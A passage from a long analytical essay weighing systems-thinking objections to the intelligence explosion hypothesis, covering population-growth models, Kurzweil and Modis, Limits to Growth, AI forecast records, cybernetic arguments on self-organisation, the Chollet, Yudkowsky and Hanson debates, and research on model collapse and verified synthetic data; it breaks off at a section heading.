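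Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the doomsday paper with von Foerster and says that it was tongue-in-cheek. On Rocha's reading, its larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that regulate themselves, which fits the paper's call for a peoplo-stat. However, the doomsday paper also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep feeding the growing population for at least three more generations, so part of the extrapolation was serious.

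### Which link in the loop broke?

The 1960 paper described faster-than-exponential growth but said little about what drove it. Kremer supplied a mechanism in which population and technology each increase the other:

1. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it. The growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to population: growth rate of A = gp, where A is technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person.
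2. Better technology raises output. With a fixed amount of land, output is Apᵅ, where α is less than 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less.
3. Whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income per person is back where it started. This means that p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, doubling technology lets the land support eight times as many people.

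Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population equal to gp/(1−α), which is proportional to population. In Kremer's data, the annual growth rate rises from about 0.0003 per cent a million years ago to 2 per cent in the 1960s. The rise was uneven, and growth stopped or reversed during the Mongol invasions and the Black Death. Kremer also found that, among societies with no technological contact with one another, those with larger initial populations had faster growth in both technology and population. This comparison is better evidence for the mechanism than the rise in the growth rate alone, because many other processes could have produced a similar rise.

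The loop can still produce runaway growth when returns to research diminish considerably. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, the same research effort brings ever smaller proportional gains. With α at two-thirds, the growth rate of population is then proportional to p^(2/3) rather than p. Population still grows faster than exponentially and reaches infinity at a finite date in the model.

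The third link, from higher income to more people, broke. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to respond to better technology, so income per person gradually climbs above subsistence. Once people are rich enough, further gains in income lead them to have fewer children, and population growth slows. Technology kept improving after the 1960s, but it no longer produced a matching increase in the number of potential inventors.

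Alexander (2019), in *1960*, suggests that AI could restore the loop by turning money into researchers. A company that earns more can buy more chips and run more AI researchers on them without waiting for anyone to have children. If so, the demographic reason for the slowdown would not apply to AI. But other links in an AI loop could break, including those from research output to revenue and from revenue to working chips. The population case is a reason to check each link separately, since two thousand years of data had shown no sign that the link from income to births would fail.

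### Kurzweil's curves and Modis's objection

Computing power per dollar fell short of Kurzweil's forecast. In his 2001 essay, he extended his curve of falling computing costs and expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain, by about 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a leading consumer graphics card at the time, cost about $1,600 and performed some 80 trillion operations per second at ordinary precision, about 400 times fewer per dollar than he forecast. With the less precise arithmetic that AI programs can use, the shortfall is about fiftyfold. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, closing the gap would take another six to nine years.

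Computing did become much cheaper, but the doubling time did not keep shrinking as he had predicted. AI still advanced quickly, partly because developers spent far more than $1,000 on each system. His missed hardware forecast is therefore weak evidence against his forecasts about AI.

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to such curves, arguing that natural growth follows an S-curve. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered lists of major turning points from the Big Bang to the present and treated shorter gaps between them as faster change. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to the results, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would decline.

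The speed of AI progress since then makes this forecast look doubtful, but it is hard to score because there is no objective list of turning points. Kurzweil later used similar lists as evidence of acceleration, and his argument has the same problem. People remember and record recent events in more detail, so almost any list of milestones will be more crowded towards the end.

Modis's general point about S-curves is sound, but it doesn't show when growth will level off. Suppose two quantities start at 1 and grow along standard S-curves, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000. By the time a pure exponential has reached 4, they have reached 3.88 and 3.99. The difference is under 3 per cent, less than half the typical error in the 1960 population fit. Early data can therefore fit very different ceilings, so a forecaster can't locate the ceiling without knowing what causes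 it.

### The limits to growth

People who predicted limits have a mixed record too. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s and 1980s, as Eberstadt recounts in *Doom and Demography*. Famine on that scale did not come, and von Foerster's prediction that people would have enough to eat was closer to the truth.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, made a more careful case. Its model, World3, used Forrester's system dynamics to link population, food, industrial output, pollution and non-renewable resources. Two reinforcing loops drive growth, because more people have more children and more factories produce more of the equipment needed to build factories. Damping loops slow growth through hunger, pollution and the rising cost of extracting the remaining resources. Eberstadt calls the result a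 "computer-model apocalypse of overpopulation", which leaves out how the model worked.

The delays matter most because they can let growth carry the system past a level it can sustain before the damping loops take full effect. Pollution takes years to do its damage, and a young population keeps growing after families become smaller. In the main scenario, industry has to put more and more of its capital into obtaining resources and has too little left to replace worn-out factories. Industrial output falls, food production follows and population declines later in the twenty-first century. The book presented its scenarios as possible patterns of behaviour rather than dated predictions, but it concluded that existing trends would end growth within a hundred years.

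The economist William Nordhaus attacked this approach in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), which dealt with Forrester's previous model. He argued that the model's assumptions had little support in data and that it left out prices and continuing technical progress. When a metal becomes scarce in a market, its price rises, so buyers use less of it, mining companies look for more and engineers develop substitutes. All of this happens before the metal runs out, and nobody has to plan it.

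Meadows and colleagues did test better technology, including more abundant resources, pollution controls and higher farm yields. In their model, relieving one limit generally allowed growth to continue until it met another. But they added these improvements as assumptions, so scarcity did not cause more innovation in the model. Nordhaus was thus objecting that the model lacked an important feedback loop. Systems thinkers make the same objection to the intelligence explosion hypothesis, but the loops they say it omits would slow growth.

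Later comparisons with data have not settled the dispute. In *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008), Graham Turner found that the world had followed the main scenario fairly closely. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington found the closest match with two other scenarios. One assumes more resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes rapid technical progress and ends in a milder decline. These scenarios had barely separated by the time her data ended, so a good fit during the decades of growth is weak evidence for a later collapse. The forecast of an infinite population had a similar weakness, because a good fit up to 1960 was little evidence of what would happen later.

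### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they expected in six months generally took six to 18.

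Todd includes his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The biggest miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

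Revenue also grew faster than expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But Todd cites an assessment that events overall had moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

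Forecasters did not always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent. The actual score was 40.7 per cent. The median was also fairly close on two tests of programming and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. So far, the surprises have been in AI's capabilities and revenue rather than its effect on the economy as a whole.

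These results count against dismissing fast AI forecasts as hype, because forecasters who assumed a return to slower progress did worse. However, they do not show that AI progress is self-reinforcing. Todd attributes his early errors mainly to giving too much weight to the chance that progress would slow down again after speeding up in 2024. More spending, more chips or better training methods could cause a lasting increase in the pace of progress, whether or not AI does the research. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to acceleration because they cannot go above 100 per cent.

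Forecasts can keep proving too low even after a feedback loop has begun to weaken. In 1980, world population was 12 per cent above even the doomsday equation's forecast. But the growth rate had peaked in the 1960s and then fallen, mainly because people were having fewer children.

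## In what sense do the arguments assume a closed system?

The doomsday equation failed because it left out how families would respond to higher incomes. Critics make a similar complaint about the intelligence explosion when they say that the argument treats AI as a closed system. They can mean at least four things by this:

1. No new information enters. The AI gets better by working on itself, without learning anything more about the outside world.
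2. Improvement happens inside one machine or company, which needs little from anyone else.
3. Outside inputs such as chips and human labour stay fixed, or the argument leaves them out.
4. The surroundings do not react. Rivals, customers and governments behave as they did before.

An argument can make one of these assumptions without the others. For example, a forecaster might assume that an AI company collects new data every day but has a fixed number of chips.

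### Can anything organise itself in isolation?

The worry about information goes back to the early days of cybernetics. In 1960, the year of the doomsday equation, von Foerster also published a talk that he had given at a conference on self-organising systems. He told his hosts that there are no such things. The proof, which comes near the beginning of von Foerster's *Understanding Understanding* (2003), runs as follows:

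1. Imagine a finite universe inside a shell that lets no heat through. Part of it is a system that organises itself, and the rest is that system's environment.
2. As the system becomes more orderly, its entropy, a measure of disorder, falls.
3. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total entropy inside the shell to fall, so the entropy of the environment must rise by at least as much.
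4. Now shrink the shell until it encloses only the system. By the same law the system's entropy can no longer fall, so it cannot organise itself.

He kept the term anyway, for a system that "eats energy and order from its environment".

The proof rules out very little in AI, because it shows only that an AI cannot improve itself without power. A data centre takes in electricity and gives off heat, so it is open in the way the second law requires.

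Von Foerster was more interested in order than in energy. He measured order by

R = 1 − H/Hₘ

where H is the system's entropy and Hₘ is the highest entropy that its parts could have. A system with an entropy of 3 bits out of a possible 4 has an R of 0.25. It can reach 0.5 by rearranging its parts until the entropy falls to 2. It can also get there by taking in new parts that raise the maximum to 6, provided they fit in without adding disorder. Rearrangement needs only energy from outside, while growth needs new material as well.

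He then showed how much order energy alone can produce. He described small cubes with magnetised faces, floating in a box among tiny glass pebbles. If the poles form the right pattern, shaking the box turns a heap of cubes into an elaborate structure, although the shaking supplies only "cheap undirected energy". He called this principle "order from noise". It weakens the claim that a system must receive information to organise itself. But the pattern of magnets limits what the cubes can form, however long someone shakes the box. For AI, the corresponding unknown is how much improvement is already latent in the algorithms, data and chips that the process starts with.

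The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, another founder of cybernetics, reached the same slogan by logic alone. *Principles of the self-organizing system* (Ashby, 1962) treats a system's organisation as the rule that determines its next state from its present one. As Cosma Shalizi's page *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* summarises the argument, a self-organising system would have to change its own rule. If the change depends on the system's present state, that dependence was already part of the rule, so the full rule has not changed. If something outside causes the change, the system has not organised itself. Counting the outside cause as part of the system only gives a larger system with a fixed rule. A machine S can therefore appear to organise itself only when it is coupled to another machine, x, or, as Ashby put it, S "can be self-organizing within the whole S+x" (quoted in Berrisford, *More on self-organisation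 varieties*).

A program that rewrites its own code and the processor that runs it together follow one unchanging rule, so the program does not organise itself by Ashby's definition. It may still become far better at chess. The definition restricts what the process can be called but does not limit how much the program can improve. Shalizi also doubts that most people who speak of self-organisation mean this.

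Elsewhere Ashby argued nearly the opposite. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* quotes him as saying that every isolated system with fixed, deterministic laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments. He reasoned that such systems move from many possible states towards a few stable ones, which amounts to selection. Shalizi thinks this is overstated, because some chaotic systems wander through nearly all their states for ever. Ashby's two claims are compatible, because an isolated system can contain parts that adapt to one another. Neither claim establishes how fast or how far any part can improve.

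### Heylighen's brain in a vat

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen turned this tradition against Chalmers in *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), one of the 26 commentaries to which Chalmers replied. In outline, he argues like this:

1. Intelligence is an ability to deal with the world. A mind develops it by acting, sensing the results and correcting itself, through a rich and continuous exchange with its surroundings.
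2. A program that improves itself inside a computer lacks this exchange. It resembles the philosopher's brain in a vat, kept alive with no body.
3. Without outside input, self-improvement means applying a procedure to its own results again and again. Such a process usually settles at a fixed point, where another round changes nothing. Repeated square roots of 100, for instance, approach 1.
4. Artificial life bears this out. Programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer produce surprising forms at first, but then the novelty dries up.
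5. Superhuman intelligence will therefore emerge only in a distributed form, from the network of people, computers and other technology that the internet connects. Heylighen calls this network the Global Brain.

The square roots illustrate a fixed point well, but they don't show that self-application generally leads to one. Squaring is just as closed but behaves quite differently.

| Rounds | Square root, starting from 100 | Squaring, starting from 1.1 |
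|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 1.78 | 2.14 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 4.59 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 21 |
| 6 | 1.07 | 446 |
| 7 | 1.04 | about 199,000 |

The difference is in the elasticity. A 1 per cent increase in the input raises a square root by about half a per cent and a square by about 2 per cent. The square root has the same elasticity as Chalmers's own example of failure, so it illustrates how the proportionality thesis could be false but is not evidence that it is.

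Artificial life is better evidence, because people have run the programs. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs competed for memory and processor time. Parasites that used other programs' copying instructions soon appeared, but nothing remotely like an animal ever evolved. Hutter argues that if free agents in a virtual world compete for computing resources, evolutionary pressure should breed ever more intelligent ones. So far, artificial life has fitted Heylighen's view better than Hutter's.

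In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet revived the objection to a "brain in jar" in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) with the counterexample of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any record of human games. In three days it became far stronger than any person.

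One likely reason AlphaGo Zero kept improving when Tierra stagnated is that Tierra's programs only had to reproduce, which a very short program can do well. AlphaGo Zero had to beat its own latest version, so the test got harder as it improved. The rules of Go also contain everything needed to work out good play. A sealed computer can keep discovering the consequences of what it already has, in games or in mathematics, for as long as its methods and computing power allow, but it can't find out how many fish are in a lake. Assuming that no new information enters therefore rules out some kinds of progress but barely limits others. AI research lies between the two, since a researcher can deduce some properties of an algorithm but has to run experiments to discover others.

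### How much experience does a mind need?

Chalmers is more sympathetic to Heylighen's first step than the brain-in-a-vat picture suggests. He and Andy Clark wrote *The Extended Mind* (1998), which argues that a notebook or other tool can be part of a person's mind. In his 2010 paper, he proposed developing early AI in a virtual world for safety. Such a world could give the AI a simulated body and the results of its actions, though in less detail than the real world.

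The harder issue is how much contact with the world an AI needs. Chollet argued that no intelligence is truly general, and he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson dismissed the theorem as trivial and useless for drawing conclusions about the limits of AI. Yudkowsky explained why with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the chance of another head as

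(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The rule puts the probability of heads at one half before the first toss, and at about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. It does no better than guessing if the coin is fair, but it learns the bias of any unfair coin within a couple of hundred tosses. The theorem averages over imaginary worlds in which past events don't help predict future ones. In the real world, a method that learns from regularities can succeed at a very wide range of problems.

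The rule still needs tosses, so Yudkowsky accepts that learning takes experience, but he denies that this shows it takes a lot. In answer to one of Chollet's examples, he writes that it wouldn't matter if an AI needed three days to learn to control the body of an octopus. Critics then have to show that the necessary experience is slow or costly to get. They may well be able to show this for drug trials, but it would be much harder for software.

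### Stand-alone AI since 2012

Heylighen wrote before language models, which provide a fair test of his expectations. Developers first train these models to predict text, much of it from the web, and the trained models can then run offline. The early ones had no bodies and few of the sensory exchanges that Heylighen considered essential. By his account, they should have remained far behind the network of people and machines. Yet according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. The claim that intelligence needs a body of its own looks wrong, at least for abstract work.

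Heylighen's claim about information has held up better. The web records what billions of people have seen, tried and argued about, so a model's training data includes information from their contact with the world. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes this text as the product of a "cultural ratchet", the process by which each generation keeps earlier knowledge and adds to it. Heylighen had presented the network as the alternative to stand-alone AI, but developers used what the network had produced to build AI that can stand alone.

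Evans and colleagues nevertheless hold a view close to his. They argue that earlier intelligence explosions came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, rather than from better individual brains. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand the accounts' economic effects, but the accounting system coordinated more than he could have alone. They expect the next explosion to come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents.

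They cite as evidence their study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps often take the form of a debate between points of view. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate on hard problems, and the pattern grew when training rewarded only correct answers. This is good evidence that debate helps reasoning, but the debate takes place inside one model, so it also shows that a "society" of this kind can fit on one company's servers. Yudkowsky had made much the same point in reply to Chollet, writing that it hardly matters whether observers count a system as one agent or a hundred if it pursues goals coherently.

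A newer version of the objection concerns variety. Like Ord, Salvaggio (2026) compares an improvement loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, but he focuses on how the sound breaks up into noise. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argues that many AI agents are copies with the same training, so a large group of them may lack the diverse input that useful feedback requires.

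His main example is an experiment on whether AI agents can do AI research. The experimenters took research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference but not yet published. Agents had to design a study for each question, carry it out and evaluate the results, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest. They persisted with approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. This counts against those agents as researchers, but it isn't really an example of a closed system. The agents could get new information by running experiments and failed to act on it, so the example shows that an open system can stagnate too.

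### One company or a whole civilisation?

Good wrote about a single ultraintelligent machine, and much of the later debate has been about whether one machine or one project could do the improving. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden take-off.) Yudkowsky thought that a small team might find a few crucial insights, build an AI that could rewrite its own code, and leave the rest of the world behind very quickly.

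Hanson found rapid growth more plausible than a small team achieving it alone. Farming and industry had each raised the growth rate of the world economy enormously, and he thought another such change might cut its doubling time from about 15 years to weeks or months. But he expected many firms and countries to share in the growth. He argued that most innovations are small and that firms can buy or copy one another's, so a project that relied only on its own would have to outdo everyone else's combined.

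Hanson illustrated the problem with an imaginary company called UberTool. Some tools help people improve other tools, so better tools can lead to still better ones in a feedback loop. UberTool's founders claim to have found an unusually strong loop of this kind. They plan to keep their main improvements secret and use them only to make better tools, until the company can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson thought any investor would want very strong evidence before believing this plan, since no company had ever done anything similar.

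In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart's laboratory tried something similar. It developed the computer mouse and early hypertext, intending to use each new tool to help build the next. The tools changed computing, but mostly through other organisations that adopted them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was weak because it didn't improve the engineers' brains, which did most of the thinking. An AI, he argued, could improve the part of itself that thinks.

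Chip-making is a similar case on a larger scale. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the writer Ramez Naam on Intel, whose engineers use fast computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers that help design the next generation. This feedback is real, but it has not set off an intelligence explosion at Intel. As with Engelbart's tools, though, people remained a slow and necessary part of the loop.

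Later events have given some support to both sides. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design than its predecessor and needed no human games, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But language models depend on an enormous amount of human knowledge, and several companies have built similar ones, as Hanson would have predicted. Secrecy is harder to interpret. Salvaggio reports that METR had to leave the most useful evidence out of its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, because Anthropic had removed evidence that might help other companies develop similar techniques. So a leading company does keep some improvements to itself, much as UberTool would, but it also seems to think that rivals could copy them from a description, which would make a long lead harder to keep.

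An explosion could be shared among many companies, so Hanson's argument, even if correct, has more bearing on who would control it and whether others would have time to respond than on whether it would happen.

### Chollet's self-improving civilisation

Chollet went further than Hanson and denied that there would be any explosion. He argued that a human brain achieves little without a body, an upbringing and a culture. Children who grow up in the wild, for example, fail to develop ordinary human intelligence. Billions of people have lived, and none has single-handedly designed an intelligence greater than their own. If anything does, it will be civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, and a clever AI would be one more contributor. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet comparing a scientist's own thinking to the work of "a single transistor on a chip".

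Chollet's argument about people does not automatically carry over to AI. Crivello points out that a company with one good AI system could run a million copies, which nobody can do with a brilliant person. He also notes that everything that has ever happened once happened for the first time. Yudkowsky adds that civilisation had put centuries of effort into Go before AlphaGo Zero overtook it. Chollet therefore needs to explain why no machine could also outdo civilisation at designing AI. One plausible reason is that a Go program can play millions of games cheaply, while an AI designer may need expensive training runs to test an idea. But that reason is about the cost of experiments, not the collective nature of intelligence.

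Yudkowsky also doubts that large groups of people think efficiently. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online. The result supports the idea that one fast mind can beat many slow ones that communicate badly. However, the game is a poor model of research, where people can divide up problems instead of voting on a single move.

Chollet's other main claim is that civilisation has been improving itself for a long time and that its progress has been roughly linear. He argues that when one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. He repeated this in the AI Podcast Clips interview *François Chollet*, where he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but said that it does not usually lead to an explosion "because no system exists in isolation". Yudkowsky replied that world GDP has grown exponentially.

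Yudkowsky and Chollet were partly talking about different quantities. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has looked linear, although he blames bureaucracy. GDP growth does refute Chollet's statement that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice. But exponential growth of a few per cent a year is far from an explosion, so it shows that people have kept finding ways round Chollet's bottlenecks at about the same rate, not that the bottlenecks are imaginary.

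Yudkowsky notes that nuclear fission is also just a positive feedback loop, but neutrons trigger one another far faster than neurons fire. Calling civilisation a self-improving system therefore does not settle how fast its feedback loop would run if AI replaced the slowest part. How slow the remaining parts are depends on what counts as part of the loop. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and Ord's definition allows almost any answer, from people doing nearly all the work with a little help from AI to AI doing all of it. Von Foerster warned in 1960 that an observer may draw a boundary around a system and find that what is inside it does not organise itself.

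### Inputs held fixed and inputs left out

Critics often say that the explosion argument wrongly holds the rest of the economy constant. But holding inputs constant usually makes an explosion harder to derive. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the number of chips, so that A × C is the amount of AI research labour available. Suppose, purely for illustration, that efficiency grows at the rate

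dA/dt = k(A × C)^0.8

If the number of chips never changes, the exponent on A is 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency then takes about 15 per cent longer than the one before, and there is no singularity. If the system is open, so that better AI earns money that buys more chips, and C rises with the square root of A, the exponent becomes 0.8 × 1.5, or 1.2. Each doubling then takes about 13 per cent less time than the last, and efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec found the same effect when he assumed that better knowledge leads people to build more computers.

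The same applies to human labour. In Benthall's version of Bostrom's ratio, outside researchers contribute an effort β on top of the system's own. Holding β constant leaves out any help from a growing research workforce, and setting it to zero leaves out human help entirely. A modeller who gets an explosion with fixed chips and no extra researchers has made cautious assumptions about hardware and labour.

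The complaint is valid when the argument leaves out something that progress needs. Suppose each step also requires physical experiments, and the number of experiments per year cannot grow. If AI can largely make up for the shortage, perhaps by choosing experiments better, the omission may affect only the predicted pace. But if every step requires a fixed number of experiments, efficiency can rise only linearly once experiments become the limit, however capable the AI becomes. A model that omits experiments would then wrongly predict that efficiency becomes infinite. How much an omission matters depends on how easily other inputs can replace the scarce one.

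Yudkowsky allows for scarce inputs. He answers Chollet's claim that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI by imagining AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times as fast in a virtual world. They have computers but cannot do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might speed up by a factor of only about 50, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller and quicker computer experiments. Giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast might speed up progress fivefold at most.

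If the effects followed a constant elasticity, these guesses would correspond to about 0.57 for thinking speed and 0.23 for processor speed. Yudkowsky thus concedes that bottlenecks greatly reduce the gains. But a fiftyfold speed-up would still bring a year of progress about every week, which easily meets Chan and colleagues' definition of an explosion. Nobody has run the experiment, and a critic who guessed a factor of two instead of 50 would reach a very different conclusion by the same reasoning.

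### Surroundings that react

The remaining assumption is that the rest of the world does not react to self-improvement. Chollet wrote that "antagonistic processes" will arise in response and stop it. Yudkowsky answered that intelligent agents deliberately work around obstacles and often succeed, which is why the world economy did not run out of wheat in 1200.

Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, made the broadest version of the criticism in his manifesto *Resisting Reduction* (2017). He compared belief in the singularity to a religion that reduces the world to something people can compute and optimise. In an ecosystem, by contrast, many species exchange many different things, and feedback both supports and restrains their growth. People who design technology are also part of the system they are trying to change. Ito therefore preferred the term "extended intelligence", meaning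 systems that combine people and machines, and he wanted designers to aim for the health of the whole system rather than the growth of a single quantity.

Much of the systems-thinking case concerns what people ought to build. It is weaker as a forecast, because restraining feedback can arrive late or fail. Rabbits released in Australia in 1859 spread across most of the continent over the following decades, and their numbers fell sharply only after the government released a virus in 1950. The ecosystem reacted to the rabbits, but too weakly to prevent great damage.

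Chalmers made this assumption explicit by adding "absent defeaters" to his premises. The qualification protects his argument from Chollet's and Ito's objections, but limits it to what AI would do if nobody interfered. Predicting what will actually happen also requires estimating how people will react, and some reactions would strengthen the feedback loop. Investors who believe in an intelligence explosion, for example, can help pay for the chips it would need. Salvaggio notes that in November 2026 Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its first public share offering.

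## Can AI keep improving by learning from its own output?

Some critics expect a self-improving AI to run out of new information. Researchers can test this because developers already train AI models on AI-written text and code. In some experiments the models got steadily worse, and in others they outperformed models trained on human examples. The results depend mostly on whether anything outside the model checks its output before the next round of training.

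### What computation can and cannot add

The critics' worry has an exact counterpart in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let W be a fact about the world, X the data that someone has collected about it, and Y anything that a computer works out from X. Then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose someone tosses a coin out of sight, and a witness who is right three times in four reports the result. Knowing the toss for certain would be worth one bit, and the report is worth 0.19 bits. A language model could write a thousand essays about the report, and together they would still be worth at most 0.19 bits. A second witness could add to that, but further thought about the first one's report could not.

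Taken literally, the inequality seems to rule out too much. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. AlphaZero started with a short program and the rules of the game and ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. Standard information theory counts this as almost no gain, because anyone with the rules and unlimited computing power could work out the rest. But real observers have limited computing power. For example, the number 8,051 determines its own prime factors, so in the standard sense the factors add no information, yet most people would learn something from being told that they are 83 and 97.

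Finzi and colleagues therefore measure what an observer with limited computing time can learn. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they look for the one that minimises

length of the program + average bits needed to encode the data with its help

The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that such an observer can extract. The second term measures what still looks random.

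Finzi and colleagues tested language models on cellular automata, which are rows of on-off cells that a fixed rule updates repeatedly. The models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under one rule, they quickly learned all there was to learn. Under another, the result looked random and they made no progress. Under a third, they kept improving as they used more computing power. The three rules are equally simple and take the same amount of computation to run, so computation can create structure for a model to learn, but more computation doesn't guarantee it. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that such structure need not be useful for any particular task.

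### How models collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained each new generation of a language model on text written by the previous one. They first trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, further on Wikipedia articles. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words), had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation on the results.

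The researchers gave each generation of the model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first model wrote about church architecture, though not very accurately. The fifth generation after it produced a list of languages, and the ninth a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Average prediction error also rose, although the later models kept some of what the first had learned. In a second version, each generation also saw a random 10 per cent of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the original data may not be the only reason for the smaller decline.

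When AI models learn from the output of earlier models, rare patterns disappear first. Suppose a phrase occurs once in 1,000 sentences, and each model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that the phrase is missing from the first sample is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and once it is missing, later models cannot recover it.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last, the curve's spread eventually shrinks to nothing. Heylighen's expectation that a closed process will settle at a fixed point is correct in this case. But with 100 samples per generation, the variance typically falls by only about 1 per cent each time and takes some 70 generations to halve. Larger samples slow the process further.

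### Keeping the real data

New text on the internet accumulates alongside the old, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of training a series of small language models on children's stories. Each model's output either replaced the previous training data or was added to it. Replacement increased the error at every model size, while accumulation kept it level or reduced it. Larger AI models had written the original stories, so the benefit came from keeping a fixed reference, regardless of who or what wrote it. Accumulation also worked for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. For a model that generates faces, it only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

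Their proof for a simple linear model shows why accumulation helps. With replacement, every round adds one unit of squared error, so 100 rounds add 100 units. With accumulation, the new data in round i make up only 1/i of the total, and the squared error they add shrinks as 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65 however many rounds there are. If each round instead produces more synthetic data than the last but keeps no real data, the error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which reaches only 5.2 after 100 rounds but has no upper limit.

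A model trained on its own output can avoid collapse without improving. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data alongside real data can leave a model worse than one trained purely on real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping the share of real data high enough. These results should reassure people who fear that AI text will ruin the internet as a source of training data, but critics of the intelligence explosion can accept them and still ask where any improvement would come from.

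### What a checker adds

A model can improve by training on a filtered selection of its own output. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image model on 500 pictures of handwritten digits, then retrained it repeatedly on its own pictures, keeping only those that an outside checker accepted. After 40 rounds, its digits looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real pictures. Without the checker, the digits degraded badly.

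Improvement from checked output doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because each "yes" or "no" from the checker can give the model up to one bit of outside information. Yi and colleagues prove that a linear model trained this way converges to the checker's estimates, including their errors. The checker's strictness affects how fast the model converges, but not where. Unless the checker is unbiased, the early gains level off and may reverse.

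*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) had already argued that selection of this kind prevents collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) describes cases in which a verified part of the synthetic data was better for training than the full human-written dataset. How far such a loop can go therefore depends on how good its checker is, and for some tasks an almost perfect checker requires very few resources.

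### Self-play and self-made tasks

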